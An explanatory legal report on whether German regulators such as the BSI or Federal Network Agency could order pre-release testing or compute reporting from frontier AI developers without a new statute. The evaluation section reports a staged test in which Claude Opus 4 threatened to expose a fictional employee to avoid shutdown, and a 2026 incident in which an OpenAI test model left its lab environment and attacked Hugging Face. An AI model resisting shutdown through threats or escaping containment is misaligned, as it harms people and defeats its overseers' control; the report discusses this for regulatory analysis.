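# Whether German regulators can impose safety conditions on frontier AI developers without a new statute

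## The question and the authorities involved

Under German public law, an authority may burden a private person or company only if a statute authorizes it to. This rule is called the reservation of statute (Vorbehalt des Gesetzes). Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, has never passed a statute written to let a German authority hold back such a model for testing or make its developer report how much computing power it used for training. The question is whether a regulator could impose these conditions under existing law or whether parliament would have to act first.

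The question matters in practice because the leading companies release new models several times a year, and German legislation takes longer. The act naming Germany's authorities for the EU AI Act is an example. Monsees and Fuß recount in *The AI Act in Germany* that the previous government published a proposal in December 2024, the change of government forced a restart, and the bill was still in consultation on 27 May 2026, almost ten months after the EU's deadline. The act followed that summer.

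The German government is building up its own capacity for independent analysis of advanced models, according to the Bundestag press service's notice *Bundesregierung will Standards für KI-Sicherheit stärken* (2026). Bitkom, the digital industry's association, had pressed for this in its position paper *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), complaining that the government lacked a sufficiently detailed picture of what frontier models can do. The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, wants independent bodies to test powerful models before they reach the market.

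An inspector can buy a toaster and test it in a laboratory, but an unreleased AI model sits on its developer's servers, and nobody outside can examine it without the developer's permission. Few legal questions arise if the developer agrees, but if it refuses, the authority needs the power to order access.

### Frontier models, evaluation and training compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts during training until the model predicts text, images or sound well. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. A general-purpose model can do many different kinds of work, and other companies can build it into their own products. The finished product, such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool, is an AI *system*, and the model is a component of it. European law treats models and systems differently, and so does the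 German government when it explains which authority supervises what.

A model that counts as "frontier" this year may be ordinary next year. The closest legal category in the AI Act is the general-purpose model with systemic risk.

Before release, developers and outside evaluators test such models for capabilities that could do large-scale harm. German politics has focused most on hacking. At a briefing in May, printed in the Science Media Center's *Wie verändert künstliche Intelligenz Cybersicherheit* (2026), one expert pointed out that finding software flaws is useful because defenders can then repair them. But models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos are also good at exploiting the flaws they find. Evaluators can measure this by placing a model in a simulated computer network and counting how many steps of an attack it completes without help. The think tank cep, citing work by the UK's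 AI Security Institute, reports that this number rose from under two to over 20 in less than two years.

Biological testing assesses whether a model would help somebody make or spread a dangerous pathogen. In one method, two groups of people without specialist training attempt the same laboratory or planning task, but only one group can use the model, and evaluators compare the results. The relevant measure is how much the model helps beyond a textbook and a search engine, which is harder to establish than whether it can answer biology questions.

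Loss-of-control tests examine whether a model deceives its operators, evades monitoring or resists shutdown. Deputies of the opposition party AfD raised one example in a Bundestag question, reproduced in the federal government's printed reply (Bundesregierung, 2025). In a staged test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to publish a fictional employee's private information to prevent its own shutdown. The deputies said it did so in 84 percent of the scenarios. A staged test shows what a model can do under pressure that the testers designed, but it does not measure how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

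All of this requires a model that already exists. A regulator who wants to know in advance which models deserve attention needs some other signal, and the usual one is training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations a developer spends on training. Across many families of models, researchers have found that prediction errors shrink in a fairly regular way as developers put more compute into larger models and more data. Better prediction has tended to bring better performance on practical tasks, though far less smoothly. A common rule of thumb for the total is

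C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes to about 10^25 operations. The developer can work this out before training begins, and can check it against the hardware. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, get to 10^25 in about 29 days.

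The AI Act uses the same number. Above 10^25 training operations, it presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in the systemic-risk category. (The government's reply spells out the unit as operations "per second", which is a slip. The threshold counts a total. A rate would describe a data centre.)

Regulators use training compute mainly because it can be measured. It is a rough proxy for a model's capability, and it becomes less accurate as training methods improve. Developers can then reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold can miss models that would have needed well over that much compute when lawmakers set it. Regulators also cannot tell from the total what data the developer used or removed.

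### What the government has told parliament

The German government's reply to AfD deputies, published on 22 July 2025 as Drucksache 21/968, is the clearest official statement on who should supervise advanced models. The deputies' questions included whether the government planned new legislation on AI models that alter their own code, and whether it was considering a moratorium on developing AI with that potential. In a single answer, the government wrote that the AI Act regulates AI models and that the European Commission's AI Office directly supervises general-purpose ones under Articles 88 and 89. It added that it did not plan any national rules on AI models alongside this comprehensive EU regulation.

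Question 29 asked about a special licensing requirement for AI systems with human-like autonomy, and question 30 about a reporting duty for operators of self-modifying systems. The government did not say yes or no to either. It replied that the German implementing act, which ministries were still discussing, would determine which market surveillance authorities were responsible for AI *systems*. This leaves responsibility for models with Brussels, as in the earlier answer.

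An answer to a parliamentary question is not law and does not bind the courts. This one also reports a plan. The deputies did not ask whether an older German statute written for another purpose might already apply to AI developers, and the government did not address this. Still, a ministry that believed it had such a power would have had an obvious opportunity to say so.

The government knew little about the models at that point. When asked about the Claude Opus 4 tests, it said it had no further information and referred to general sources such as the International AI Safety Report. It also leaned against early regulation. In a speech on the implementing bill, printed in the official bulletin of 20 March (Bundesregierung, 2026), the digital ministry's speaker warned that others would set the standards if Germany regulated away every risk in advance.

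The tone had changed somewhat by 27 October 2026, when two more answers to parliament became public. *Bundesregierung* (Hesse, 2026) summarises both. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) expects AI to make cyberattacks more dangerous, because attackers will exploit known flaws faster and leave operators less time to repair them. The government wants independent assessment of capable models, common safety standards and reliable test methods. It is also setting aside up to €250 million for a framework contract on secure AI platforms, though the money is for services the state itself will use.

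According to the same article, the BSI retrospectively examined a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI test model left its laboratory environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. The BSI is also in contact with Anthropic about the model Mythos but has not run its own tests on it. The government does not plan a separate report on the overall risks of generative AI and refers instead to continuing observation and existing European rules.

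Hesse reports no statement on legal powers, neither a claim that a German authority could order a developer to hand over a model nor an announcement of a bill that would allow this. The other answer, on AI-written code in federal software, concerns the state as a customer. The federal IT service provider ITZBund adds contract clauses for sensitive software projects, which bind suppliers that sign them but not developers that sell nothing to the federal government.

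### How German rules rank, and how a company fights an order

Whether an authority has a power depends on finding it in the right kind of rule. From top to bottom, the kinds that matter are these:

1. The Basic Law (Grundgesetz) is the constitution. It binds parliament, the executive and the courts. If a court considers a statute unconstitutional and its case turns on that statute, it must refer the point to the Federal Constitutional Court.
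2. A statute (Gesetz) is a law that parliament has passed. This is where an authority's powers normally come from, in an empowering provision: a section that allows a named authority to take a certain kind of measure under stated conditions.
3. An ordinance (Rechtsverordnung) is a general binding rule made by the executive, for instance by a federal ministry. Article 80 of the Basic Law permits this only where a statute has fixed the content, purpose and extent of the authorisation.
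4. An administrative act (Verwaltungsakt) is a binding decision in an individual case, such as a building permit, a fine-backed instruction or an order to close a restaurant.

A ministry can create a power by ordinance only if a statute authorises it to, and an official cannot create one by letter. The sixteen federal states (Länder) have their own constitutions and statutes, but valid federal law overrides these in a conflict. EU regulations such as the AI Act apply directly in Germany, and authorities and courts must in principle disregard a German statute that conflicts with one.

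An unlawful administrative act usually remains valid until an authority or court sets it aside. Only especially grave and obvious defects make an act void from the start. A developer who is sure that an order has no legal basis therefore cannot simply ignore it. If the developer misses the deadline for challenging the order, it normally becomes final even if it is unlawful.

A company contesting an order usually files an objection (Widerspruch) with the authority within one month, though some statutes skip this stage. If the authority stands by its order, the company has another month to sue for annulment in the administrative court. Suits against a federal authority with its seat in Bonn go to the administrative court in Cologne. Appeals can go to the higher administrative court and then the Federal Administrative Court in Leipzig. After exhausting the ordinary remedies, the company may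 file a constitutional complaint.

Filing an objection or a lawsuit normally suspends a regulator's order. A statute can remove that effect, as telecommunications law does for decisions of the Federal Network Agency. An authority can also demand immediate compliance if it explains in writing why the public interest requires it. The company can then ask a court for interim relief, which the court decides after a summary review. That ruling would probably determine whether the company has to comply with a 30-day order, because a full lawsuit takes many months.

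In either procedure, the judges first look for a provision that empowers the authority to take this kind of measure. Without one, the order is unlawful, however dangerous the model may be. If there is one, the judges then check whether the facts meet its conditions and whether the burden is proportionate.

### The candidate regulators

The Federal Network Agency (BNetzA) regulates telecommunications, energy networks, post and railways. Under the KI-MIG, the German implementing act of July 2026, it is also the main market surveillance authority for AI systems, responsible for checking whether products on the market comply with the rules. Monsees and Fuß attribute the choice to the agency's experience with complex technical infrastructure and a wish to avoid creating a new authority. In the draft they describe, the financial supervisor BaFin remains responsible for AI in the financial sector,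 and the Länder supervise their own authorities' use of AI.

The BSI, also in Bonn, is the federal cybersecurity authority. Of the authorities involved, it has the technical staff with the most relevant expertise on hacking, and it is already talking to Anthropic. Because it deals with IT security, the risk that a model could help someone cultivate a pathogen is well outside its usual work.

The police and public-order authorities belong to the Länder, and each state has its own legislation for them. The public-order authority is often a municipal or district office that handles matters such as unsafe buildings and dangerous dogs. Both are responsible for averting danger in general, not only danger from particular technologies. Few are likely to employ anyone who could evaluate a frontier model.

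Unlike the other authorities, the AI Office in Brussels is part of the European Commission, and German law does not govern it. It supervises general-purpose models as such, watches for unforeseen risks from them and reports these to the member states, as the Bundesregierung noted in 2025. Companies can challenge Commission decisions before the EU's General Court in Luxembourg.

Germany's new AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI) is not on this list because *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes its mandate as purely non-regulatory.

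### The testing order and the reporting order

"Safety conditions" could mean anything from a request to a ban, so this report uses two invented orders to make the question specific. Each is an administrative act that a German authority addresses to one named frontier AI developer, without the developer's consent or a new statute. The authority can enforce either order with penalty payments. The report assumes that the developer has an establishment in Germany, so that the question of legal power stays separate from the difficulties of reaching a company abroad.

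The *testing order* requires the developer to submit a new model for a 30-day official evaluation and not to release it in Germany until the 30 days are over. The developer must give the authority enough access to test for dangerous cyber, biological and loss-of-control capabilities. Release means making the model available to customers or the public, as a download or through an online service; use inside the company does not count. The order does not require the model to pass. If the evaluators found something alarming and the authority wanted to block the release beyond the 30 days, it would have to issue a further decision, which would also need a legal basis.

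The *reporting order* requires the developer to report every training run above 10^25 operations within two weeks of the run passing that number. The report gives the dates of the run and the compute used. The developer does not have to hand over the model or wait for a reply, and it may release the model whenever it likes.

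## The rule that a burden needs a statute

The judges' first question rests on a principle German lawyers call the lawfulness of administration (Gesetzmäßigkeit der Verwaltung). It has two parts: reservation of statute, which requires an empowering provision, and precedence of statute (Vorrang des Gesetzes), which forbids an authority to act against existing law. Durner's *Die Gesetzmäßigkeit der Verwaltung* applies precedence to everything the state does, but reservation only to certain kinds of activity.

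Suppose a statute lets shops stay open until ten in the evening, and a municipal office orders a bicycle shop to close at six. The order is unlawful because it contradicts the statute, which takes precedence. Now suppose the office orders the same shop to report every electric bicycle it sells within two weeks, and no law forbids such reports or protects the shop's sales figures. This order contradicts no statute, but it is still unlawful because no statute allows the office to demand the reports.

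A company may do whatever the law does not forbid, but an authority needs a statute to impose a burden. An official who argues that nothing in German law prohibits a compulsory test of an AI model has therefore addressed only the precedence of law. Under the reservation of law, the official must also identify a statute that authorises the test.

Much of what authorities do burdens nobody and so needs no empowering provision. The BSI can invite a developer to a meeting or ask for a copy of its test results. Its contact with Anthropic about Mythos also needs no such provision, as long as the company is free to end it.

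### From the monarchy to the Basic Law

The rule, known as the reservation of statute, dates from the constitutional monarchies of the nineteenth century, before Germany was a democracy. It originally separated matters that needed parliament's consent from those the monarch could decide alone. The king's government ruled on its own authority and did not need a parliamentary majority, but the parliaments, which mostly represented people with property, won the right to consent to laws that affected freedom or property. Bavaria's constitution of 1818, for example, required the consent of the estates for any new general law of that kind. The monarch kept control of the army, the civil service and the running of schools and prisons.

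Otto Mayer, a professor in Strasbourg, supplied the doctrine's terms in his 1895 textbook on administrative law. He wanted officials to act in forms as predictable as a court's, and modelled the administrative act on the court judgment. Prussian judges had already begun to enforce limits on official power, most famously in the Kreuzberg judgment of 1882, which concerned the police.

The rule protected people only as long as someone other than the executive made the statutes. In March 1933 the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which removed that protection by letting Hitler's government enact statutes without parliament.

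The drafters of the Basic Law responded in 1949 by placing the constitution above the legislature as well. Before then, according to Wollenschläger's *Constitutionalisation and deconstitutionalisation of administrative law in view of Europeanisation and emancipation*, that primacy had been controversial and at best weakly developed. Article 20(3) binds the legislature to the constitutional order, and the executive and the courts to "law and justice".

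That sentence expressly covers only the precedence of statute. Courts and scholars derive the reservation of statute from it, together with the principle of democracy and the basic rights. The basic rights give the clearest textual support, because several of them, including Article 12 on occupational freedom, allow restrictions only by or pursuant to a law. "Pursuant to" means that parliament need not impose each restriction itself, as long as the authority for it can be traced back to a statute. A German ministry cannot make general rules on its own authority, unlike the French government, which can do so in fields that the constitution does not reserve for parliament.

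In 1959 Fritz Werner, the president of the Federal Administrative Court, described administrative law as constitutional law in concrete form. In practice, an order without a statutory basis violates a company's basic rights, provided it can invoke them, and the company may then bring a constitutional complaint before the Federal Constitutional Court.

### Predictability and parliament's authority

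The rule has two standard justifications, democracy and the rule of law. *Grundkurs Verfassungsrecht I* (Kirchhof 2012), a course outline by a former judge of the Constitutional Court, describes the precedence and reservation of statute as the place where the two meet.

The rule-of-law justification is that people should be able to find out in advance what the state can demand of them. A company planning a months-long training run, for example, has an interest in knowing whether an authority can hold back the resulting model for 30 days.

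The democratic justification is that elected representatives should decide how to weigh competing interests. A compulsory test trades the public's safety against a company's freedom and its customers' access to a product. Members of parliament debate such trade-offs in public, with the opposition present, and can be voted out. The official who signs an order has no electoral mandate. For the most important questions, the Constitutional Court goes further and requires parliament to settle the substance itself, under the essentialness doctrine.

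A rule can satisfy one of these justifications but not the other. If the BSI published a detailed testing guideline with a clear compute threshold, fixed deadlines and a list of the tests, developers could predict exactly what the authority would demand, probably better than they could from a statute. The guideline could still not impose the burden, because parliament never decided on it. A statute that let the BSI do "whatever seems useful" would have parliament's approval, but developers could not predict what the BSI would demand.

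In the early 1960s, some lawyers wanted to strengthen the rule on constitutional grounds, and Wollenschläger recounts that one critic complained of "boundless constitutional purism". The dispute was largely about whether to extend the rule to benefits such as subsidies. The two camps were not divided over the rule's core case, an order that burdens somebody.

A more practical objection is that a danger may develop faster than parliament can legislate. German law partly addresses this through broad powers that parliament grants in advance, above all in police law, but an authority must still have a statutory basis before it acts.

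### Prisoners, pupils and the end of the exempt zones

For more than two decades under the Basic Law, the rule largely did not apply to pupils, civil servants, soldiers and prisoners. Lawyers said that these groups were in a "special power relationship" (besonderes Gewaltverhältnis) with the state and so were part of its internal operations, where the administration could make its own rules. According to Gröpl (2022), in *Staatsrecht II*, basic rights applied to them in a limited way or not at all until 1972–73.

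The Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) ended this in its prisoners' letters decision (1972), which held that the state can restrict prisoners' basic rights only by statute or on the basis of one. The justice ministers of the Länder had agreed on service rules for prisons, which no parliament had passed. Under these rules, the prison governor monitored prisoners' letters and could hold one back if its contents threatened the aims of imprisonment, the security or order of the prison, or public order. A prisoner named Gerhard P. went to court over a letter and lost in Celle in 1968, but the BVerfG ruled in his favour.

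The judges set the Celle ruling aside because it violated Gerhard P.'s freedom of expression, not because a statute was missing. They were willing to tolerate restrictions without a statutory basis for a transitional period, to give parliament time to act.

The government (Bundesregierung) then drafted a prison act. Its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über den Vollzug der Freiheitsstrafe und der freiheitsentziehenden Maßregeln* explained that the tasks of the prison authorities and the drastic consequences for prisoners' freedom had to follow clearly from statutory rules. Until then, the only statutory rules had covered prison work and solitary confinement.

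The new act left out almost everything about youth prisons, and the Länder filled the gap with uniform administrative rules for nearly thirty years. Then a young prisoner in North Rhine-Westphalia challenged the monitoring of his letters and his punishments for fighting, which were the loss of television for fourteen days and of half his shopping allowance for a month. The BVerfG (2006) found no sufficient statutory basis for either the monitoring or the punishments.

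This second decision is more useful for AI regulation than the first, because the state's side argued for nearly every substitute for a statute that a regulator might think of. It argued necessity, but the judges held that an interference needs its own statutory basis even if the reasons for it are compelling. They also rejected the administrative rules, although these were detailed and applied nationwide, because such rules by their legal nature cannot satisfy the requirement of a statute. Parliament had authorised the federal government to regulate youth prisons by ordinance, but the government had never done so, and the unused authorisation could not support a measure either. The judges also refused to let the prison rely on the provisions for adults.

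The young man still lost, because the judges again allowed a transitional period, until the end of 2007, for measures that were indispensable to running the prisons. An AI regulator seems unlikely to qualify for the same exception. It is meant to keep existing state institutions working when a court finds that their legal basis is missing. A prison cannot run without some form of discipline, but no German institution would collapse if a developer released a model without an official test. A transitional period is also a poor argument for starting a new kind of interference.

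More generally, the two decisions establish that a close relationship with the state does not weaken the rule. If prisoners are entitled to a statutory basis, an authority can hardly deny one to a software company on the ground that its industry is strategically important or that it already works with the state.

### Tasks and powers

People sometimes put the rule as a demand for "explicit" authority. This is right in one sense and misleading in another.

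A statute can cover a technology without naming it, so the police do not need a drone act to act against a dangerous drone. Lawmakers often choose broad words because they cannot foresee the next invention. For example, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), a bill sent to parliament in June 2026, would let the Federal Police prohibit the operation of an "information technology system" that poses a danger of certain criminal attacks on IT security. The provision does not mention AI, but it could still apply if somebody used a language model to run such an attack. The police would have to show that the computer system running the model met the definition and that the danger existed.

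A statute can also set broad conditions. Under § 41 of the BSI Act, in the version of the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie und zur Regelung wesentlicher Grundzüge des Informationssicherheitsmanagements* (2025), the interior ministry may forbid operators of critical facilities to use a critical component if its use is likely to impair public order or security. § 41 still identifies who may act, against whom, and what the ministry may forbid. The 2006 decision allows general terms, but it requires the statute itself to set out the conditions for an interference with sufficient precision.

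The statute must grant the authority a *power* (Befugnis). Statutes about authorities usually also assign a *task* (Aufgabe). A task provision describes the authority's field and what it should achieve there. It justifies hiring staff and spending money, but it does not entitle the authority to give orders to anyone outside it.

The BSI Act is a good place to see this, because both kinds of provision stand a few pages apart. Section 1, as printed in lexmea's *BSI-Gesetz* (2025), makes the BSI the "central body" for information security at national level. The basic task clause goes back to 2009. In the wording that the research service of the Bundestag quoted in 2019, the BSI "promotes security in information technology". By 2024, as the same service of the Bundestag set out, the clause also contained the aim of ensuring the availability, integrity and confidentiality of information. Several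 of the provisions that follow are quite different in kind:

| Provision of the BSI Act | Content | Effect on a company |
|---|---|---|
| § 1 | The BSI is the central national body for information security | None |
| § 3 | The BSI has a general task and a list of specific ones | None by itself |
| § 15 | The BSI may probe publicly reachable systems for known weaknesses | The company must tolerate the probe |
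| § 16 | The BSI may order telecommunications providers to take certain measures against significant dangers | The provider must comply |
| § 33(5) | Certain companies must report changes to their registered details, most of them within two weeks | The duty follows directly from the statute |
| § 41 | The interior ministry may ban critical components | The operator must stop using them |

If the BSI wanted to base a compulsory model test on § 3, its lawyers would argue roughly as follows. The BSI has the task of promoting IT security. Frontier models are becoming a serious threat to IT security. The BSI cannot promote security against a threat it does not understand, and it cannot understand an unreleased model without examining it. Therefore it may order the developer to hand the model over.

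An authority may need a power to do its job properly, but that is a reason to ask parliament for the power, not proof that the authority already has it. The higher regional court in the youth prison case had also inferred a power from a task. The statute gave youth prisons the task of educating inmates towards a law-abiding life, and education required knowledge of the prisoner's social surroundings, so the court concluded that the governor could read his letters. The BVerfG rejected this reasoning because powers to interfere with basic rights do not follow from a mere assignment of tasks.

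The structure of the BSI Act also supports this rule. In § 15, parliament expressly allowed the BSI to probe systems from the outside as part of one of its tasks, even though such a probe doesn't require the owner to do anything. That permission would have been unnecessary if assigning the task were enough to authorize the probe.

The BSI seems to read its act the same way. In October 2025 it told parliament that it could not use its knowledge of attackers and their tools outside the government's networks. It was able to identify servers that attackers were using, for instance by how they communicated, and it asked for permission to search the internet for them. It also considered its § 16 powers insufficient to protect the public comprehensively against cybercriminals. The BSI would have had little reason to ask if it thought "promotes security" already covered the matter. The Bundesregierung's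 June 2026 bill follows the same logic. It proposes a legal basis for the BSI to request technical information, and new powers for the Federal Criminal Police Office, including for tasks the office already has. A bill is weaker evidence than a judgment, because ministries sometimes propose provisions just to remove doubt, but in this case there is also a judgment.

A provision that says an agency "monitors" something gives it no more power to impose burdens than one that says it "promotes" something. If a statute said only that "the Federal Network Agency monitors the safety of advanced AI models", the agency's staff could read developers' published safety reports, commission research, and buy access to a released model like any other customer and test it. They could also write to a developer with questions, but they could not make it reply.

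If the statute also said, "It may require developers to provide the information needed for this purpose," the agency would have a legal basis for a reporting order. It would still have no basis for imposing a 30-day delay, because a power to demand information does not include a power to stop a product from going on sale. The provision has to cover the kind of measure the authority takes.

Older law drew the line between task and power less strictly. The Prussian provision behind the Kreuzberg judgment described the "office" of the police, but judges treated it as a source of powers. In 2002 the Constitutional Court also allowed the federal government to issue certain public warnings on the basis of its general responsibility for governing the country. But a warning leaves the company legally free to carry on, whereas both sample orders are enforceable commands.

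### The court's checklist

When a company challenges an administrative act, judges follow a fairly fixed sequence of steps. *Verwaltungsrecht AT 1* (Alpmann Schmidt, 2021), a set of flashcards for law students, lays out the sequence. For example, suppose the BSI uses § 16 of the BSI Act to order a telecommunications provider to send its customers' infected devices commands that remove a particular piece of malware.

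1. *Provision.* Is there a statutory basis for this type of order? Yes. The Bundestag put exactly this measure into § 16.
2. *Competence.* Has the right authority acted? Only the BSI may use § 16, so an identical order from a municipal office would fail here.
3. *Procedure.* An authority must normally hear the company before burdening it and must give reasons for a written order. Section 16 adds that the BSI has to consult the BNetzA and obtain the agreement of the federal data protection commissioner.
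4. *Conditions met.* There must be a significant danger to one of the interests that § 16 protects, such as the federal government's communications technology. The BSI must name the malware. The provider must be technically able to carry out the order, at a cost it can reasonably bear.
5. *Lawful consequence.* The BSI may order only what § 16 allows. It could not use the malware as an occasion to make the provider change its prices. Where the statute leaves the authority a choice, as the word "may" usually does, judges check that it recognised the choice and made it for proper reasons.
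6. *Proportionality.* The order must be suitable for a legitimate aim, no milder measure may be equally effective, and the burden must not be out of proportion to the benefit.

Regulators often need separate legislation that authorises them to apply existing rules. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products, but Germany still had to decide which authority would apply them. A 2026 bill before the Bundestag would create the legal basis for the BSI to do so as market surveillance authority.

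An authority that forgot to hear the company can often do so later, even during the lawsuit, but it cannot make up for a missing statutory provision, because it has no power to create one.

Citing the wrong provision is a less serious defect than having no legal basis. In a case about supervised urine tests in prison, the BVerfG required authorities and courts to name the legal basis. But administrative judges apply the law of their own accord, so if the authority relied on the wrong section and another one supports the order, they can usually uphold it on that other basis, as long as this does not change the order's essential character. A regulator's mistaken citation therefore does not guarantee that an AI developer will win. The developer's lawyers have to be confident that no provision in force would support the order.

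### The two orders at the first step

Assume for now that no specific statute covers either order, and leave the general danger-prevention clauses aside.

The testing order combines access to the model, the examination itself and the 30-day delay, and a provision would have to support each of them. The authority could not rely on its task of promoting or monitoring security, for the same reason that the youth prison's claim failed. The Hugging Face incident may show that the risk is real and be an excellent reason for testing models, but it would not give the authority the power to order a test. Neither would an internal guideline or the developer's consent to a test of its previous model.

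The reporting order is much milder than the testing order, but a court considers mildness at the sixth step, under proportionality. The reporting order still compels the developer to report, so it needs a provision that lets the authority demand the information. Without one, it fails at the same point as the testing order, before the court reaches proportionality.

Neither order contradicts a German statute. A court would still annul both, as it would the order about electric bicycles, because no statute authorizes them. (Whether they conflict with the AI Act is a separate question, since an EU regulation also takes precedence over a German authority's order.) The statutory text needed for the reporting order could be very short. Parliament needed one paragraph in § 33 of the BSI Act to make other companies report changes within two weeks.

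## How much parliament must decide itself

Parliament could answer the judges' first question with a single sentence, such as "The Federal Network Agency may take the measures needed to keep advanced AI safe." That would give the agency a power, not just a task. But it would also leave the agency to make every difficult decision, including which companies are covered, how long they have to wait and what happens to a model that alarms the testers.

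The Federal Constitutional Court limits this kind of delegation through the essentialness doctrine (Wesentlichkeitstheorie). The more severely a measure affects basic rights, the more of it parliament must settle in the statute itself. According to *Reichweite der Wesentlichkeitslehre* (2015), a paper by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), the doctrine determines both which matters need a statute and how detailed that statute must be.

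Many of the cases are about schools. In the early 1970s ministries commonly reformed schools by ordinance, until the courts stopped this after the prisoners' letters decision. School law is Länder law, and the Federal Administrative Court can largely review only violations of federal law, so, as Wollenschläger points out, it could review these cases only under the federal constitution.

In one case the Constitutional Court distinguished between expelling a pupil and making a pupil repeat a year. Expulsion is a severe interference, especially if it shuts the pupil out of a whole type of school, so a statute that only named the subject and left all the conditions to an ordinance was not enough. Repeating a year is much milder, and the circumstances vary so much that parliament could not reasonably write all the conditions, so a ministry could set them by ordinance.

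Similarly, a statute authorizing the testing order would have to settle more than one authorizing the reporting order, because the testing order keeps a finished product off the market for a month, while the reporting order requires a few dates and figures.

Severity is the main criterion, but the research service also lists the number of people affected, long-term effects and serious financial consequences. Reasons for leaving more to the executive include rapid change in the field, dependence on non-legal expertise, and parliament's limited time and knowledge. The Court does not treat political controversy as a criterion, although several commentators think it should. Germans argued bitterly about the spelling reform of the 1990s, but in 1998 the Court held that teaching the new spelling was not an essential matter and that the general aims of education in Schleswig-Holstein's school act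 were a sufficient basis for it.

Under the spelling case, an old, general provision can support a measure that nobody had in mind when parliament passed the provision, as long as the measure is not too severe. Without a new statute, the BNetzA or the BSI could try this argument for the reporting order if it found a broad power to demand information. The testing order would be harder to defend, because even if the wording of an old provision covered it, the developer could argue that parliament had never decided to let an authority hold back AI models.

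### Statute, ordinance and individual decision

When only parliament may decide a matter, it must do so by statute. Some scholars would accept a simple parliamentary resolution for certain matters, but the Constitutional Court does not. A Bundestag resolution calling on the BSI to test every frontier model would therefore give the BSI political support but no new power.

Parliament may leave other matters to an ordinance, within the limits of Article 80(1) of the Basic Law. The statute must specify the "content, purpose and scope" of the authority it grants (in the English translation on Legislationline), so parliament has to make clear what the ministry may regulate, for what purpose and how far it may go. The ministry can pass this authority on, for instance to the BNetzA, only if the statute allows it, and only by ordinance.

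The authority handling an individual case decides whatever the law leaves open. If a statute allowed the BNetzA to test a model for "up to 30 days", an official could decide that ten days were enough for a minor update.

The German Federal Constitutional Court applied Article 80 strictly in its climate decision, the *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021). The Federal Climate Change Act of 2019 fixed annual emission amounts up to 2030. For later years, it required the government to set decreasing amounts by ordinance in 2025 and gave the Bundestag a say in the ordinance. The judges unanimously found this insufficient because parliament had to set the amounts itself or lay down essential criteria for calculating them. The full German reasons explain that the act left open when and by how much the amounts had to fall. If it had required equal steps, for example, one could have calculated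 their size.

The Bundestag's say in the ordinance did not fix this, because approving a ministry's text does not involve the same public debate as passing a law. That debate is one of the main reasons for requiring a statute.

An AI statute could easily have the same defect. A clause such as "The ministry shall determine by ordinance which AI models require testing" leaves every decision about testing to the ministry, and a Bundestag veto over the ordinance would not fix that. Emission cuts affect practically everybody in Germany, whereas a testing duty would apply to a small number of companies. The Court might therefore accept less detail in an AI statute, but probably not a delegation without limits.

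### When a law is definite enough

Essentialness concerns who makes a decision. Definiteness (Bestimmtheit) is a separate requirement that the law be clear enough for people to foresee how an authority may use it and for judges to check whether the authority kept to it. The two overlap because a statute that could mean almost anything leaves the decision to the executive. According to the Federal Constitutional Court, an authorisation to make ordinances must be more definite the more serious its effects are.

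A law can be definite without being exact, and German statutes often use undefined legal terms (unbestimmte Rechtsbegriffe) such as "reliable" and "necessary". Applying these terms is different from exercising discretion. If a statute says that an authority "may" act against an "unreliable" operator, the authority can choose whether to act, but judges normally decide for themselves whether the operator was unreliable. In some fields, including forecasts and risk assessments, courts also give the executive some leeway in applying the term.

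### The Kalkar decision

The leading case on how specific a law on technology must be concerns a nuclear reactor. On 18 December 1972, the licensing authorities granted the first partial construction permit for the SNR-300, a prototype fast breeder at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A fast breeder is designed to produce more fissile material, mainly plutonium, than it consumes. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued to stop the reactor.

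The plaintiff lost in Düsseldorf. On appeal, the higher administrative court in Münster doubted that the statute behind the permit was constitutional. Section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1959 required a licence for nuclear installations and set conditions for granting one, but it did not list the types of reactor it covered. The Münster judges thought that breeders and the handling of plutonium could have such drastic consequences for citizens that parliament had to decide on them specifically. In August 1977 they suspended the case and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

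The German Federal Constitutional Court upheld section 7 a year later. *Kalkar Case 1* (1978, English translation) rejects the idea that every important decision belongs to parliament. The Basic Law gives some far-reaching decisions to others, such as the chancellor, who sets policy guidelines, and the executive has democratic legitimacy too. But the Court held that only the legislature could decide whether Germany should use nuclear energy, because of the effects on citizens' freedom and living conditions. The legislature also had to set the rules for licensing installations.

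Parliament had taken both decisions in the Atomic Energy Act. It did not also have to approve each type of reactor or declare that it accepted the risks of breeders. However, if unforeseen developments cast doubt on its original decision, the constitution could oblige it to reconsider. The judges did not think this had happened yet. Kalkar was only a prototype, and a decision on the large-scale use of breeders would not come before the 1990s. Until then, parliament and the government had to judge the uncertain prospects, because judges had no legal criteria for doing so. (Engineers finished the reactor, but it never went into operation, and the site is now an amusement park.)

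That left definiteness. An applicant for a licence had to take "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". German lawyers call this standard the state of science and technology (Stand von Wissenschaft und Technik). The Court compared it with two less demanding standards that lawmakers use:

- *Generally recognised technical rules* are what most practitioners accept. An authority can establish them fairly easily, but they lag behind new developments.
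- *The state of the art* (Stand der Technik) does not depend on general recognition or confirmation in practice. It is more current, and authorities and courts find it harder to establish the relevant facts.
- *The state of science and technology* also includes the latest scientific knowledge. If scientists consider a precaution necessary and engineers cannot yet build it, the authority must refuse the licence.

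The judges accepted the third standard even though it left the most work to authorities and courts. They thought rigid safety rules, if parliament could write them at all, would hold back both technical development and the protection of basic rights. They called the alternative "dynamic protection of basic rights" (dynamischer Grundrechtsschutz). For example, if researchers discovered that a certain steel cracked under radiation, an applicant could no longer rely on it, even though parliament had not changed the act. The judges also considered the executive better equipped than parliament to keep reassessing such risks. In their view, the public had to tolerate some legal uncertainty where the alternatives were impractical rules or none.

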